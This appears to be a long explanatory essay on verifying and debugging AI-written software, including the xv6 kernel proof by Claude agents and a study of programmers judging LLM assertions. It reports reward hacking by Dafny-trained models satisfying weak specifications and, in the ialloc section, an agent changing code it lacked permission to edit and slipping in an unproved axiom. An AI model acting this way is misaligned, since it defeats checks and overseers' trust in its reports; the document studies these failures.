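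One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this code. A ZIP file contains a number giving the size of its compressed contents, and the program used this number without comparing it with the actual size of the file. A 156-byte file with this number set to several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then allocated only 23 bytes, and longer data could overwrite other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

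The agent found no memory faults in the application code. This is weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems, because Lean already prevents most such faults in any program. The fuzzers could also have missed wrong answers in parts that the theorems didn't cover.

### Exploiting a weak specification

De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". A program cannot game a proof by memorising test cases, because the proof has to cover every case. But it can still exploit a specification that is too weak, just as GenProg exploited weak tests by returning an empty list.

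Tan trained models to write verified Dafny programs, rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted their work. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but they had often written trivial programs that satisfied weak specifications. After he removed the tasks that allowed this and changed the training, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Bursuc and colleagues found the same weakness when they inspected a sample of successful answers to their benchmark. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The proofs were valid, but often for a different program from the one people had wanted.

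A model can also copy a fault from the code into the specification. Ding and colleagues describe a C compiler, written by Claude, with a function that recognises C's reserved words. To save time, the function rejected any word that didn't begin with one of 16 characters, so it wrongly rejected `nullptr`. When they asked Claude Code to write a specification from the function alone, it included the same restriction, so the faulty code would have satisfied the specification.

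FM-Agent works out what a function should do from the code that calls it. An AI model then reasons through the function in ordinary language, and the tool tries to confirm each suspected fault with a test. It found 522 new faults in systems of up to 143,000 lines that their developers had already tested. No proof checker verifies the model's reasoning, so FM-Agent can find faults, but a clean result doesn't prove that the code is free of them.

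### How well programmers judge specifications

De Moura expects AI models to draft specifications as well as proofs. People would then have to read the formal specification and confirm that it is what they meant. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested a simple version of this task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026).

The researchers recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and a postcondition written as a Python *assertion*, a line that reports an error if a condition is false. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and the researchers had found one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions. Participants judged whether each assertion they saw was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

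The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 in both cases, and it was no lower when they were wrong. The researchers found no sign that more experienced programmers did better.

One function returned the items that two lists had in common, in order and without repeats. The incorrect assertion gave the wrong result when an item appeared twice in the first list, much as the clinic's program did with two patients called Anna Berg. Only 10% of the participants who saw the assertion noticed the error.

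These rates would make review a weak filter. If one assertion in ten were wrong, reviewers with the same accuracy would approve about half of the wrong ones and reject about a quarter of the right ones. About 7% of the assertions they approved would still be wrong.

Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Participants who saw an incomplete explanation were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw none, though the researchers did not report that difference as statistically significant. The incomplete explanations also made participants significantly more confident.

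The experiment has important limits. The researchers designed it to study the explanations and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only afterwards. They used assertions from old models and chose functions on which those models had made at least one mistake. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot. Reading a Python assertion is also different from reading a theorem in Lean, but there is little reason to expect most programmers to find Lean easier.

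People may do better judging examples than formulas. In follow-up interviews with ten other programmers, those who thought an assertion was wrong usually looked for an input that would break it. A computer can do much of that search and show the result. Few people would approve the faulty assertion after seeing that it required 1 to appear twice in a list without repeats.

Hickey proposes several automatic checks before anyone reviews a specification. One confirms that at least one input satisfies the preconditions, because any program meets a specification that applies to no inputs. Another deliberately breaks the program and checks that the proof then fails. For the zlib theorem, engineers could replace both functions with ones that copy their input. The theorem would still be true, so they would know it was missing a requirement.

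### Whether anyone has to read the proof

Computer scientists debated the value of such proofs long before AI models could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and that publication alone isn't enough. They argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because these proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back the message "VERIFIED" with 20,000 lines of proof.

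Proof assistants largely answer the worry that people won't check dull proofs carefully, since a kernel checks the last line as thoroughly as the first. The argument still applies to the specification and the trusted base, which no kernel can check. Building independent Lean kernels is a social process of the kind the three had in mind, because different people test each other's work. Specifications get less of this attention. De Moura describes a team that was verifying a method for keeping distributed computers in agreement and found an inconsistency, missed by two other tools, in an earlier formal verification of the same method.

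### From the proof to the machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification confuses algorithms, which are mathematical objects that people can prove theorems about, with running programs, which are physical processes. No proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Even with its proof, for example, the appointment program could fail if the computer's memory were faulty.

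Fetzer was right that a proof can't give certainty about a machine, but engineers rarely need certainty. They use mathematics to predict how a bridge will behave, and they test the assumptions about steel and wind separately. They can use a proof about software in the same way if they know which assumptions it depends on.

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates that code faithfully. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler that does not. When it compiled the login program, it secretly made the program accept a password Thompson had chosen. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted the code for both tricks. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code, and the compiled version would keep putting them back. Someone could prove the source code of both programs correct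 and still miss the backdoor.

Engineers have since found partial defences. They can compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler. In 2013 a group working on seL4 checked its machine code directly against the C code, so the seL4 proof no longer relied on the C compiler being correct. De Moura applies a similar principle to AI, arguing that the company supplying the model should not also control the proof checker.

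Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs to see how much these gaps matter in practice. They found 16 faults, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong answers. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the verified part to the network and the disks, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

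Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) provide a better comparison, because they tested verified and ordinary software in the same way. They generated random C programs and looked for disagreements between compilers. They reported more than 325 faults, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or produced wrong code. One of them, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. The early faults in CompCert were outside those stages. In one case, its mathematical description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor didn't have. After the developers fixed such problems, the researchers found no more wrong code from CompCert in about six years of computing time.

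Fetzer's gap existed in both studies, as it did in the Lean runtime, but it was small enough to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could automatically find 13 of the 16 faults they had found.

Amazon does something similar with Cedar, its software for deciding who may access what. Its engineers proved properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, but customers run a separate Rust version that is about ten times as long. Every night the engineers send both versions around 100 million random requests and compare the answers. They release a new version only when the model, the proofs and these tests are all up to date.

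## Case study: a concurrent operating system kernel verified with AI agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved a theorem about the exact bytes of a compiled operating system kernel, whereas Amazon's proofs cover a model of Cedar. The kernel is xv6, the small teaching system that Zhang and colleagues' agents imitated, and it runs on several processors at once. Claude agents wrote the proof under the direction of the two MIT researchers.

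People, including Kaashoek, wrote xv6, so the project tests whether agents can do most of the work of verifying a parallel program that people already understand. It can't show that engineers can verify a machine-written program. The proof, however, is itself a very large machine-generated text, and the researchers relied on it without having to read it.

### Size and cost

The first version, from September 2026, took 77 days. By the October revision, which added proofs about programs that run on the kernel, the project had taken 102 days. The kernel then had 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions, and the proof had about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about 331,000 of those lines, including a copy of the kernel's bytes in a form Rocq can read, and agents wrote the rest.

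On an average day of the xv6 project, agents added about 12,400 lines of proof. By the figures in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), one person working on seL4 averaged about 10,000 in a year. The xv6 proof is also much longer for its kernel's size:

| | Lines of proof | Per line of kernel code |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 200,000 | 23 |
| xv6, everything | 1,597,440 | 240 |
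| xv6, written by agents | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| xv6, written by agents about the kernel alone | 724,667 | 109 |

These ratios aren't directly comparable. The seL4 proof in the table is about the C code of a kernel that runs on one processor and handles interrupts only at a few chosen points, and it leaves out devices that write directly to memory. The xv6 proof breaks each machine instruction into several smaller steps, and interrupts, other processors and the disk controller can act between them. But seL4's theorem covers everything the kernel does, while the main xv6 theorems cover selected properties.

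Agents also write longer proofs than people would. Human experts use commands that search for a proof step automatically, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents spell out many steps so that Rocq could check them faster. An agent later translated the whole development into Lean, and the Lean version was about half as long.

The two researchers worked for at most 204 days between them. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions and also paid to rent some large virtual machines. They started with advantages the seL4 team didn't have, including the Iris library and a detailed formal description of RISC-V, the family of processors that xv6 runs on.

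### Reasoning about one thread at a time

An ordinary Hoare triple is hard to use when another thread can change a variable between two lines of code. *Concurrent separation logic* solves this by tracking which thread owns each piece of memory. The statement `count ↦ 12` means that the clinic's appointment counter holds 12 and that no other thread may access it. To prove that a line of code reads or writes the counter safely, an engineer must show that the thread running it has this ownership.

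The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate pieces of memory. Nobody can prove `count ↦ 12 ∗ count ↦ 12`, because that would give two threads the same counter.

Locks pass ownership from one thread to another. The engineer chooses a condition P for each lock to protect. For the counter, P is that `count ↦ v` for some number v. A thread that takes the lock receives P, and it has to give P back to release the lock. The proof for one front desk goes like this:

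- After taking the lock, the desk owns `count ↦ v`.
- After it reads the counter, adds one and writes the result, it owns `count ↦ v + 1`.
- The counter still holds some number, so the desk can give P back and release the lock.

The proof of one thread's code doesn't refer to the code of any other thread. If another thread's code accessed the counter without taking the lock, the proof of that code would fail. A general theorem about the logic guarantees that threads proved separately in this way are safe together in every interleaving. The engineer therefore proves each function once, however many processors run it, instead of checking a rapidly growing number of possible execution orders.

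The lock needs different treatment, because several threads may try to take it at once and none of them can own it. Its memory belongs to an invariant:

```
lock ↦ v  ∗  ( (v = 0 ∗ P)  or  v = 1 )
```

The invariant is that either the lock holds 0 and P is stored with it, or the lock holds 1 and some thread has taken P. A thread can use this memory only for a single indivisible step, and must leave the invariant true afterwards. To take the lock, a thread swaps in a 1 and gets back the old value in one such step. If the old value was 0, the thread takes P; otherwise it tries again.

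This logic can catch the clinic's double booking, which a race detector would miss. When a desk checks the ten o'clock slot and then releases the lock, it gives up ownership of the calendar, so the earlier check no longer proves that the slot is free. If the specification allows a desk to book only free slots, the proof fails at the booking step.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich couldn't write a postcondition for the kernel as a whole, because a processor never finishes running it. They proved instead that a processor can safely keep running it forever. Each function's caller must show that it is safe to continue after the function returns. The disk controller follows the same ownership rules as a thread, so the kernel gives it ownership of a piece of memory with each request and gets ownership back afterwards. Every lock also has a rank, and a thread may normally take only locks that rank above those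 it already holds, which prevents deadlocks like the one between the clinic's two desks.

### What "echo hello world" has to print

The main theorem about xv6's behaviour restricts what the kernel can print on its console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the kernel can print only "hello world" or one of several permitted error messages. This holds for every possible timing of the processors and devices, and after any series of power cuts and restarts.

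Among other things, this requires the disk to still contain the right shell and `echo` program after each restart. The kernel must also start both programs correctly, and two shells must not compete for what the user types. The October version also covers commands that save text to a file, read it back or pass it from one program to another.

The theorem allows for users who damage the system. For example, typing `echo xx > /sh` replaces the shell with the text "xx". After that, the console may show anything, though the kernel's own invariants still hold. Users can also run an unverified program in a sandbox. Such a program could print a fake prompt, so the theorem then guarantees nothing about the console until the next restart.

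The theorem is about the compiled bytes, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base. If the compiler had introduced a bug or a backdoor like Thompson's that made the theorem false, the agents could not have finished the proof.

The agents had to prove that the compiler's optimizations were correct. For example, xv6 divides by 360 in one place, and the compiler avoided the slow division instruction. It divided by 8 with a shift, then divided by 45 by multiplying by a very large constant and keeping the last 64 bits. The same method works with small numbers on a machine that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 16. There, multiplying by 13 divides any multiple of 5 by 5, because 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 1. Similarly, 10 × 13 = 130, which leaves 2. The method gives the wrong answer for a number that isn't a multiple of the divisor, so the agents had to show that xv6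 used it only on exact multiples.

Because the proofs are about compiled bytes, even a small change to the source code moves instructions and breaks proofs throughout the kernel. The researchers made 26 updates to xv6, and people would be very unlikely to agree to repair the proofs by hand that often. In the 25 cases the researchers could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours.

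The remaining trusted base includes Rocq's proof checker, the processor description, a script that converts the kernel file for Rocq, and the researchers' own model of memory, devices and power cuts. Someone who wants to know exactly what the console theorem means has to read 4,627 lines of definitions, about 70% of the kernel's length, and trust a processor description of about 21,000 more. Only 1,591 of the 4,627 lines describe what the console may show. Most of the others describe the machine, so engineers could reuse them for another program.

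### What people decided and what agents did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. They used many of these simply to ask an agent to finish the proof of a particular function. They used the long ones mostly to tell an agent which abstraction to use, or to reject one it had proposed. They ran up to eight sessions at once. For large changes, a more capable model planned the work and gave smaller tasks to cheaper ones.

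Agents also wrote most of the specifications for individual functions. The researchers could check these less carefully because they aren't part of the final theorem and only need to fit the functions and their callers. If a specification is stronger than what its function does, the function's own proof fails. If it is too weak for the callers, their proofs fail. If it requires something impossible, no caller can ever use the function.

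This exposed one fault that separate proofs had missed. Two parts of the kernel write to the console, one for users' programs and one for the kernel's own messages, and they could interfere with each other. Each part had a valid proof, but both proofs assumed sole ownership of the same device, so the final theorem couldn't combine them.

Nothing comparable ensures that the final theorem is the right one. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to file away the notes on finished work. It replied that the proof of crash safety was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every power cut, so it didn't cover the recovery of a user's files. An agent had recorded this in the notes, but the researchers hadn't read that far because the notes included so many minor details.

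Agents were poor at choosing abstractions. Their file system specifications described the individual bytes on the disk, and became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Agents also needed help deciding which thread should own what, although they were good at completing proofs once somebody had settled this.

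When an agent worked on a problem that the researchers admit they hadn't understood well enough, it often kept adding lemmas and special cases for days without getting closer to a proof. In those cases, the researchers threw the work away and started a new agent with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts.

Other agents could sometimes help a stuck agent make progress. One agent spent about two days revising its design for a part of the file system, and asking it to rethink didn't help. Two fresh agents then reviewed the design, and the three exchanged about ten drafts over a few hours. The first agent finished the proof roughly two hours later.

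### The ialloc episode

The clearest case of an agent going wrong involved `ialloc`, the function that allocates an *inode*, a numbered record on the disk that describes a file. The function finds an unused inode, marks it as taken, unlocks that part of the disk, and then uses the inode's number to get the copy that the kernel keeps in memory. It holds no lock between the last two steps, so the proof has to show that no other thread could have freed or changed the inode in the meantime.

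The agent couldn't prove this. On one attempt, it changed xv6 so that `ialloc` no longer unlocked that part of the disk. The resulting proof would have been about a different kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed because the agent didn't have permission to change the official xv6 code.

On another attempt, the agent filled the gap with an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The new axiom appeared in an automatic report that listed every axiom behind the final theorem. Rocq's checker alone would not have stopped either attempt, so the project depended on these two ordinary precautions.

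The agent had failed because the claim was false. Another function, `iput`, lets go of a file's copy in memory when a program has finished with it, and frees the inode if the file has been deleted. It marked the inode as free on the disk before it had dropped its own reference to the copy in memory. Two programs could then interfere like this:

| Step | First program | Second program | References in memory | Inode on disk |
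|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deletes a file and marks its inode free | | 1 | free |
| 2 | releases the lock on the inode | | 1 | free |
| 3 | | creates a file and gets the same inode | 2 | in use |
| 4 | | deletes that file, but sees another reference and leaves the inode alone | 1 | in use, no name |
| 5 | drops its reference | | 0 | in use, no name |

At the end, no program can reach the inode, but the disk still lists it as in use, so the kernel can't give it to another file until the next restart.

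The fix was to mark the inode as free only after dropping the reference. The researchers weren't sure of it at first, because it handled inodes in a way no other file system code did. They added it to the official version of xv6 after proving the kernel correct with the change.

Even after the repair, the proof of `ialloc` was difficult. It had to show that no directory listed the new inode, that the inode didn't belong to a deleted file that some program still had open, and that a clean-up routine that runs at start-up couldn't interfere. For the last point, the researchers used a token that the clean-up routine needs to run and that the kernel's proof permanently gives up when start-up ends.

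The agent never spotted the fault in `iput`. A proof can fail because the program is wrong, the invariant is too weak or the agent has missed an argument, and somebody has to find out which before the agent tries again.

### Thirteen faults

The work uncovered ten faults in the kernel, one in xv6's text-searching program `grep`, and two in the tools that describe RISC-V processors:

| Where | Fault | Possible result |
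|---|---|---|
| Kernel, files | Marked an inode free too early | Nobody could reuse the inode until a restart |
| Kernel, files | Let programs use ".." and create files inside deleted directories | The kernel crashed |
| Kernel, files | Didn't limit how many names a file could have | The count overflowed and deleting a name crashed the kernel |
| Kernel, files | Didn't log a write that failed halfway | The file showed the new text, then went back to the old |
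| Kernel, processes | Turned interrupts back on too early | A processor could go to sleep while a program was waiting to run |
| Kernel, processes | Changed a process's parent without the right lock | Other processors could change it at the same time |
| Kernel, processes | Didn't clear old instructions from the processor's cache | A program could run part of an earlier program |
| Kernel, processes | Let `kill(0)` mark an unused slot as killed | A later program died as soon as it started |
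| Kernel, console | Had two routes to the console with no shared lock | The output buffer overflowed |
| Kernel, start-up | Didn't switch on a hardware feature it relied on | The kernel failed on hardware that follows the standard |
| `grep` | Mistook a full buffer for the end of the file | A line of 1,023 bytes or more silently ended the search |
| RISC-V description | Updated a memory mapping without checking that it still existed | One processor could restore a mapping that another had removed |
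| Lean version of the description | Evaluated both halves of "A and B" even when A was false | The modelled processor behaved wrongly |

At least four of the ten kernel faults depend on the timing of several activities, so ordinary tests could easily miss them. The start-up fault survived because people had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a RISC-V computer and happens to switch the feature on. The fault in `kill(0)` broke none of the kernel's invariants. The researchers found it while writing down what `kill` should do, before proving anything about it.

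A faithful copy of any of these kernel faults would have passed GPT-5.4's comparison of Zhang and colleagues' generated system with the original xv6.

The first fault in the RISC-V description made the modelled processor behave worse than it should, so the agents got stuck and somebody investigated. A model that behaves better than the real machine is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich looked for such errors by running 77 small tests on their model and on a circuit board, a simulated processor and QEMU, and found 35 discrepancies. Many didn't matter to xv6. But their disk model carried out requests in order, while QEMU could reorder them. The disk driver's proof relied on that order, so they had to correct the model and repair the proof.

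### How far the result reaches

The theorem does not guarantee that the kernel will keep making progress. A kernel that froze after the user typed `echo hello world` would still satisfy the theorem, because it would print nothing incorrect. The ranking of locks rules out one common cause of freezing in practice. The researchers have also not proved that secret data can't leak from one program to another.

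The proof's memory model lets processors delay writes and reorder reads, but the RISC-V standard allows more kinds of reordering, and the theorem doesn't cover processors that use them. The kernel can still stop deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for inodes in memory.

The researchers reported these results themselves, but the code is public, so others can check the proof. A 24-core machine can rebuild and check everything in about 81 minutes.

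Size is a more serious limit. The researchers typed about nine prompts for every ten lines of the kernel. At that rate, a program of a million lines, like the Rust version of Bun, would take about 900,000 prompts, or 42 years at the pace of these two people. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because about a fifth of what the agents wrote isn't specific to xv6 and could be reused for other programs. Nobody knows how the need for human design decisions grows with program size, and a much larger project would be a first step toward measuring it.

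A test on code that agents wrote would also show how much the researchers' knowledge of xv6 mattered. The kernel counts the references to each open file but never checks whether the count overflows. This is safe only because a limited number of files can be open at once, and the proof had to include that reason. In machine-written code, a similar shortcut may be unsafe, or safe for a reason nobody knows. Agents might also make verification easier by writing the code and proof together and choosing designs that are simple to verify, which xv6's developers had not tried to do.

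The engineers would also have to keep such a proof up to date while agents kept changing the program. At 35 minutes per change, agents repairing the xv6 proof one change at a time could handle only about 41 changes a day, even though the kernel has fewer than 7,000 lines.

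## Finding the cause of a fault in code nobody wrote by hand

When the agent working on xv6 got stuck on `ialloc`, the researchers could at least start their search from the unfinished proof. Engineers usually have to find the cause of a failure without one.

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, divide debugging into reproducing a failure, finding its root cause and correcting the error. They cite early studies in which finding the cause took 95% of the effort. That phase really contains two jobs, so it helps to count four steps:

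- *Reproduce* the failure, so that it happens on demand.
- *Narrow down* the circumstances that matter, such as the input, the change or the lines of code.
- *Explain* how those circumstances lead to the failure.
- *Repair* the code and check that the failure has gone.

With an automated test, an engineer can often reproduce a failure and narrow it down without understanding the program. To explain the failure, someone has to understand the code that remains after narrowing it down and whatever that code relies on. Repair usually requires the broadest knowledge, because other code may depend on the behaviour the engineer wants to change. But few repairs require understanding the whole program unless its modules are badly separated.

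Cleve and Zeller define a cause as something without which the failure would not have happened. They argue that reading the code alone therefore never proves a cause, and that an engineer has to remove the suspected cause, run the program again and see whether the failure disappears. This test works equally well on code that nobody can explain.

### Searching the history by halves

*Bisection* finds the change that introduced a failure. An engineer starts with an old version that works and a new one that fails, tests the version halfway between them, and repeats the search in the half that must contain the change. Searching n versions takes about log₂(n) tests, or about 20 for a million versions. If coding agents produce ten times as many versions, the engineer needs only three or four more tests.

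Intermittent failures make this slower, because a bad version can pass by luck and misdirect the search. Suppose a failure appears in one run in ten. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5% over 20 steps, the engineer needs 57 clean runs before calling a version good. If a randomised scheduler triggers the failure in half of all runs, nine clean runs are enough.

Bisection also narrows a fault down only to a single change, however large that change is. An engineer who traced a new failure in Bun to the merge of the Rust port would still have about a million lines to search.

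### Delta debugging

*Delta debugging* can search within a large change, and it can find several changes that cause a failure only in combination. Suppose the clinic's program printed both patients called Anna Berg last week but, after eight changes, prints only one today. Change 3 made the program discard any entry identical to the one before it, and change 6 removed dates of birth from the entries, which made the two Anna Bergs identical. The program would still print both patients if only one of these two changes had been made.

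Bisection would test the program after change 4, then after change 6, then after change 5, and blame change 6. The delta debugging algorithm, called *ddmin*, tries the changes in different combinations. It splits them into two groups and tests each group alone. If neither group fails, it makes the groups smaller, testing each one and then everything except that group. Whenever a combination fails, the algorithm discards the other changes and carries on with what is left. On the clinic's eight changes, it goes like this, leaving out combinations it has already tried:

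| Test | Changes applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | works |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | works |
| 3–6 | 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6; 7 and 8 | all work |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | fails, so drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | works |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | fails, so drop 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6, each alone | all work |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | works |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | fails, so drop 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | fails, so drop 5 |

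The algorithm stops there because changes 3 and 6 each work alone. It has run 16 tests, although eight changes can be combined in 254 ways, not counting none or all of them. If the engineer knows that removing changes from a working combination never breaks it, the algorithm needs only eight of these tests.

Cleve and Zeller guarantee that once ddmin finishes, removing any single remaining change makes the failure disappear. A smaller combination of changes may still cause the failure, but finding it could require testing every subset. For n changes, ddmin needs about log₂(n) tests at best and n² + 3n at worst.

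One trial of the method used a single 178,000-line change to GDB, a widely used debugger, split into 8,721 small edits. Most combinations of edits produced a program too inconsistent to test, but the algorithm still found the one edit responsible for the fault after 470 tests of about three minutes each. Grouping the edits by function reduced this to 97 tests. The grouping required a little knowledge of how the program was organised, but nobody had to know what the functions did.

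The same algorithm can shrink an input. An early version of the Mozilla browser crashed when it printed a certain web page. In 57 runs, the algorithm cut the page from 896 lines to one. It also reduced 95 user actions to three, which amounted to opening the print dialogue and clicking Print.

### Scoring the suspicious lines

An engineer who has a test suite but no earlier working version can compare the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. This is *statistical fault localisation*. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) gives a common formula, called Ochiai, for how suspicious a line is:

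score = e_f / √((e_f + n_f) × (e_f + e_p))

Here e_f is the number of failing tests that ran the line, n_f the number of failing tests that did not, and e_p the number of passing tests that ran it. The score is 1 for a line that every failing test ran and no passing test did. If the clinic has ten tests and two fail, the scores might look like this:

| Code | Failing tests that ran it | Passing tests that ran it | Score |
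|---|---|---|---|
| Discard a repeated entry | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Read the list | 2 | 8 | 0.45 |
| Fill in a missing telephone number | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Print "no appointments" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The passing test that discarded an entry checked only the alphabetical order. The formula still ranks the right line at the top, but the ranking doesn't show whether the engineer should delete the line or put the dates of birth back.

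*Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, reports that Ochiai has done better than other formulas in experiments, but it also describes a barrier that changing the formula alone doesn't overcome. Some faults consist of missing code, which has no line to score. Races are also hard to locate this way. The clinic's two desks run exactly the same lines whether or not they lose an appointment, so those lines score the same.

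The method also needs a test that fails because of the fault, and users' reports rarely include one. *SBEST* (2024) examined 60 bugs reported with crash details and found that only two had such a test.

### Recording a run and playing it back

Engineers debugging a parallel program may have to put most of their effort into reproducing the failure. *Record and replay* lets them capture the failure once and repeat it, which helps with failures that disappear when someone tries to observe them.

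*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that began at Mozilla and works on ordinary Linux programs. rr saves the result of every request the program makes to the operating system, such as reading a file. It also uses a counter built into the processor to record exactly where it switched between threads. During replay, rr supplies the same results and switches threads at the same points, so the program passes through the same states again. An engineer can then run the program backwards from a crash to the moment when a wrong value first appeared.

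rr avoids unpredictable memory accesses by running only one thread at a time. O'Callahan and colleagues report that recording slowed programs with little parallelism by less than a factor of two, but highly parallel ones slow down much more. rr will record a data race if it happens to switch threads at the right point, but it can't record a failure that depends on weak memory ordering. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes recording only the scheduling of threads and the messages they send each other, which lets the threads keep running in parallel.

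The recorder still has to be running when the failure happens. If the failure happens once a month on one of a hundred servers, engineers may have to record all of them for weeks.

### A C compiler that sixteen agents wrote

Anthropic's C compiler shows how far a mechanical search can narrow down the cause of a fault in a large machine-written program. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in Rust in early 2026. They produced about 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment.

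With no agent in charge, each one chose its next task and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

The sixteen agents then moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one enormous test. Every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so together they got no further than one agent would have.

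Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that he could treat as correct. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If it didn't, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. With one bad file among 4,096, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in 12 builds. Different agents now had different failing files, so they could work on different faults.

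Some files worked separately but failed together, like the clinic's changes 3 and 6, and the project needed delta debugging to find those pairs.

The method depended on a narrow interface between files. Both compilers follow the same conventions for how one piece of code calls another, so files from each can go into the same kernel. The method also depended on having GCC, and a completely new product has no such counterpart.

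Once an agent knew which Linux file the compiler had got wrong, it still had to find, explain and repair the fault in the compiler itself. Repairs became the main obstacle. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to every change, but he reports that new features and fixes still frequently broke existing functionality when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations.

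Several of these remained when he published his account. The compiler couldn't produce small enough 16-bit code to start Linux on x86 processors. Its version was more than 60 kilobytes, over Linux's limit of 32, so it used GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy. The compiler failed on some projects, and even its fastest code was slower than the code GCC produces with all optimisation switched off.

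Chris Lattner, who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner thought design and stewardship become more important when the writing of code is automated. The agents' trouble with repairs fits that view, but this evidence comes from one model from early 2026, and Carlini chose the project to find that model's limits.

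### Eight database incidents

Narrowing down the cause of a fault is harder in a live system that engineers can't stop, copy or rebuild at will. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes how Claude Code handled eight incidents in ten days at a large technology company. The system sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and e-mail, and has about 406,000 lines of code, including 182,000 lines of tests. An AI agent on the Replit platform built the first version, and many of that version's faults appeared only under real load.

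Seven of the eight incidents ended with a lasting fix. In the other, the program kept running out of memory because it loaded an entire audience at once. The team doubled the program's memory limit, which stopped the crashes but didn't fix the cause.

Incidents that depended on several activities running at once went much less smoothly. There were five of these, and in all five the agent's first explanation or fix was wrong:

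| Incident | First idea | What worked | What the agent couldn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary waited for its own lock | Save the status earlier | Stop holding the lock | Which locks were in use |
| A lock failed to release | Check whether the release succeeded | Keep the same database connection | Which locks were in use |
| Messages went out slowly | Speed up the checks on each message, then five other ideas | Raise a limit in a settings file | Live measurements of throughput |
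| An update found its row deleted | Blame an older, unrelated problem | Skip rows that no longer exist | Which environment it was looking at |
| A retry after a deadlock lost data | Undo everything and try again | Undo only the failed part | The full deadlock report |

In development the agent could read any file and run any test. In production it had only partial logs, and a person had to run its database queries, so brief locks were gone by the time the results came back. The application's log cut off the deadlock report before the part that showed what had caused it, although the database's own log contained the full report. During the summary incident, the agent could see the locks only by writing code to inspect them and releasing it to production. Each release took about twelve minutes to go through the pipeline.

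Pinto concludes that missing access was a bigger problem for the agent than poor reasoning. The agent lacked some access in all five of these incidents, but in four of them it also made a reasoning error when it had the information to avoid it. For example, the limit that slowed the messages was in a file the agent could have opened. A difference of one incident is weak evidence for ranking one problem above the other, and Pinto acknowledges that the study can't show that better access would have prevented the wrong guesses.

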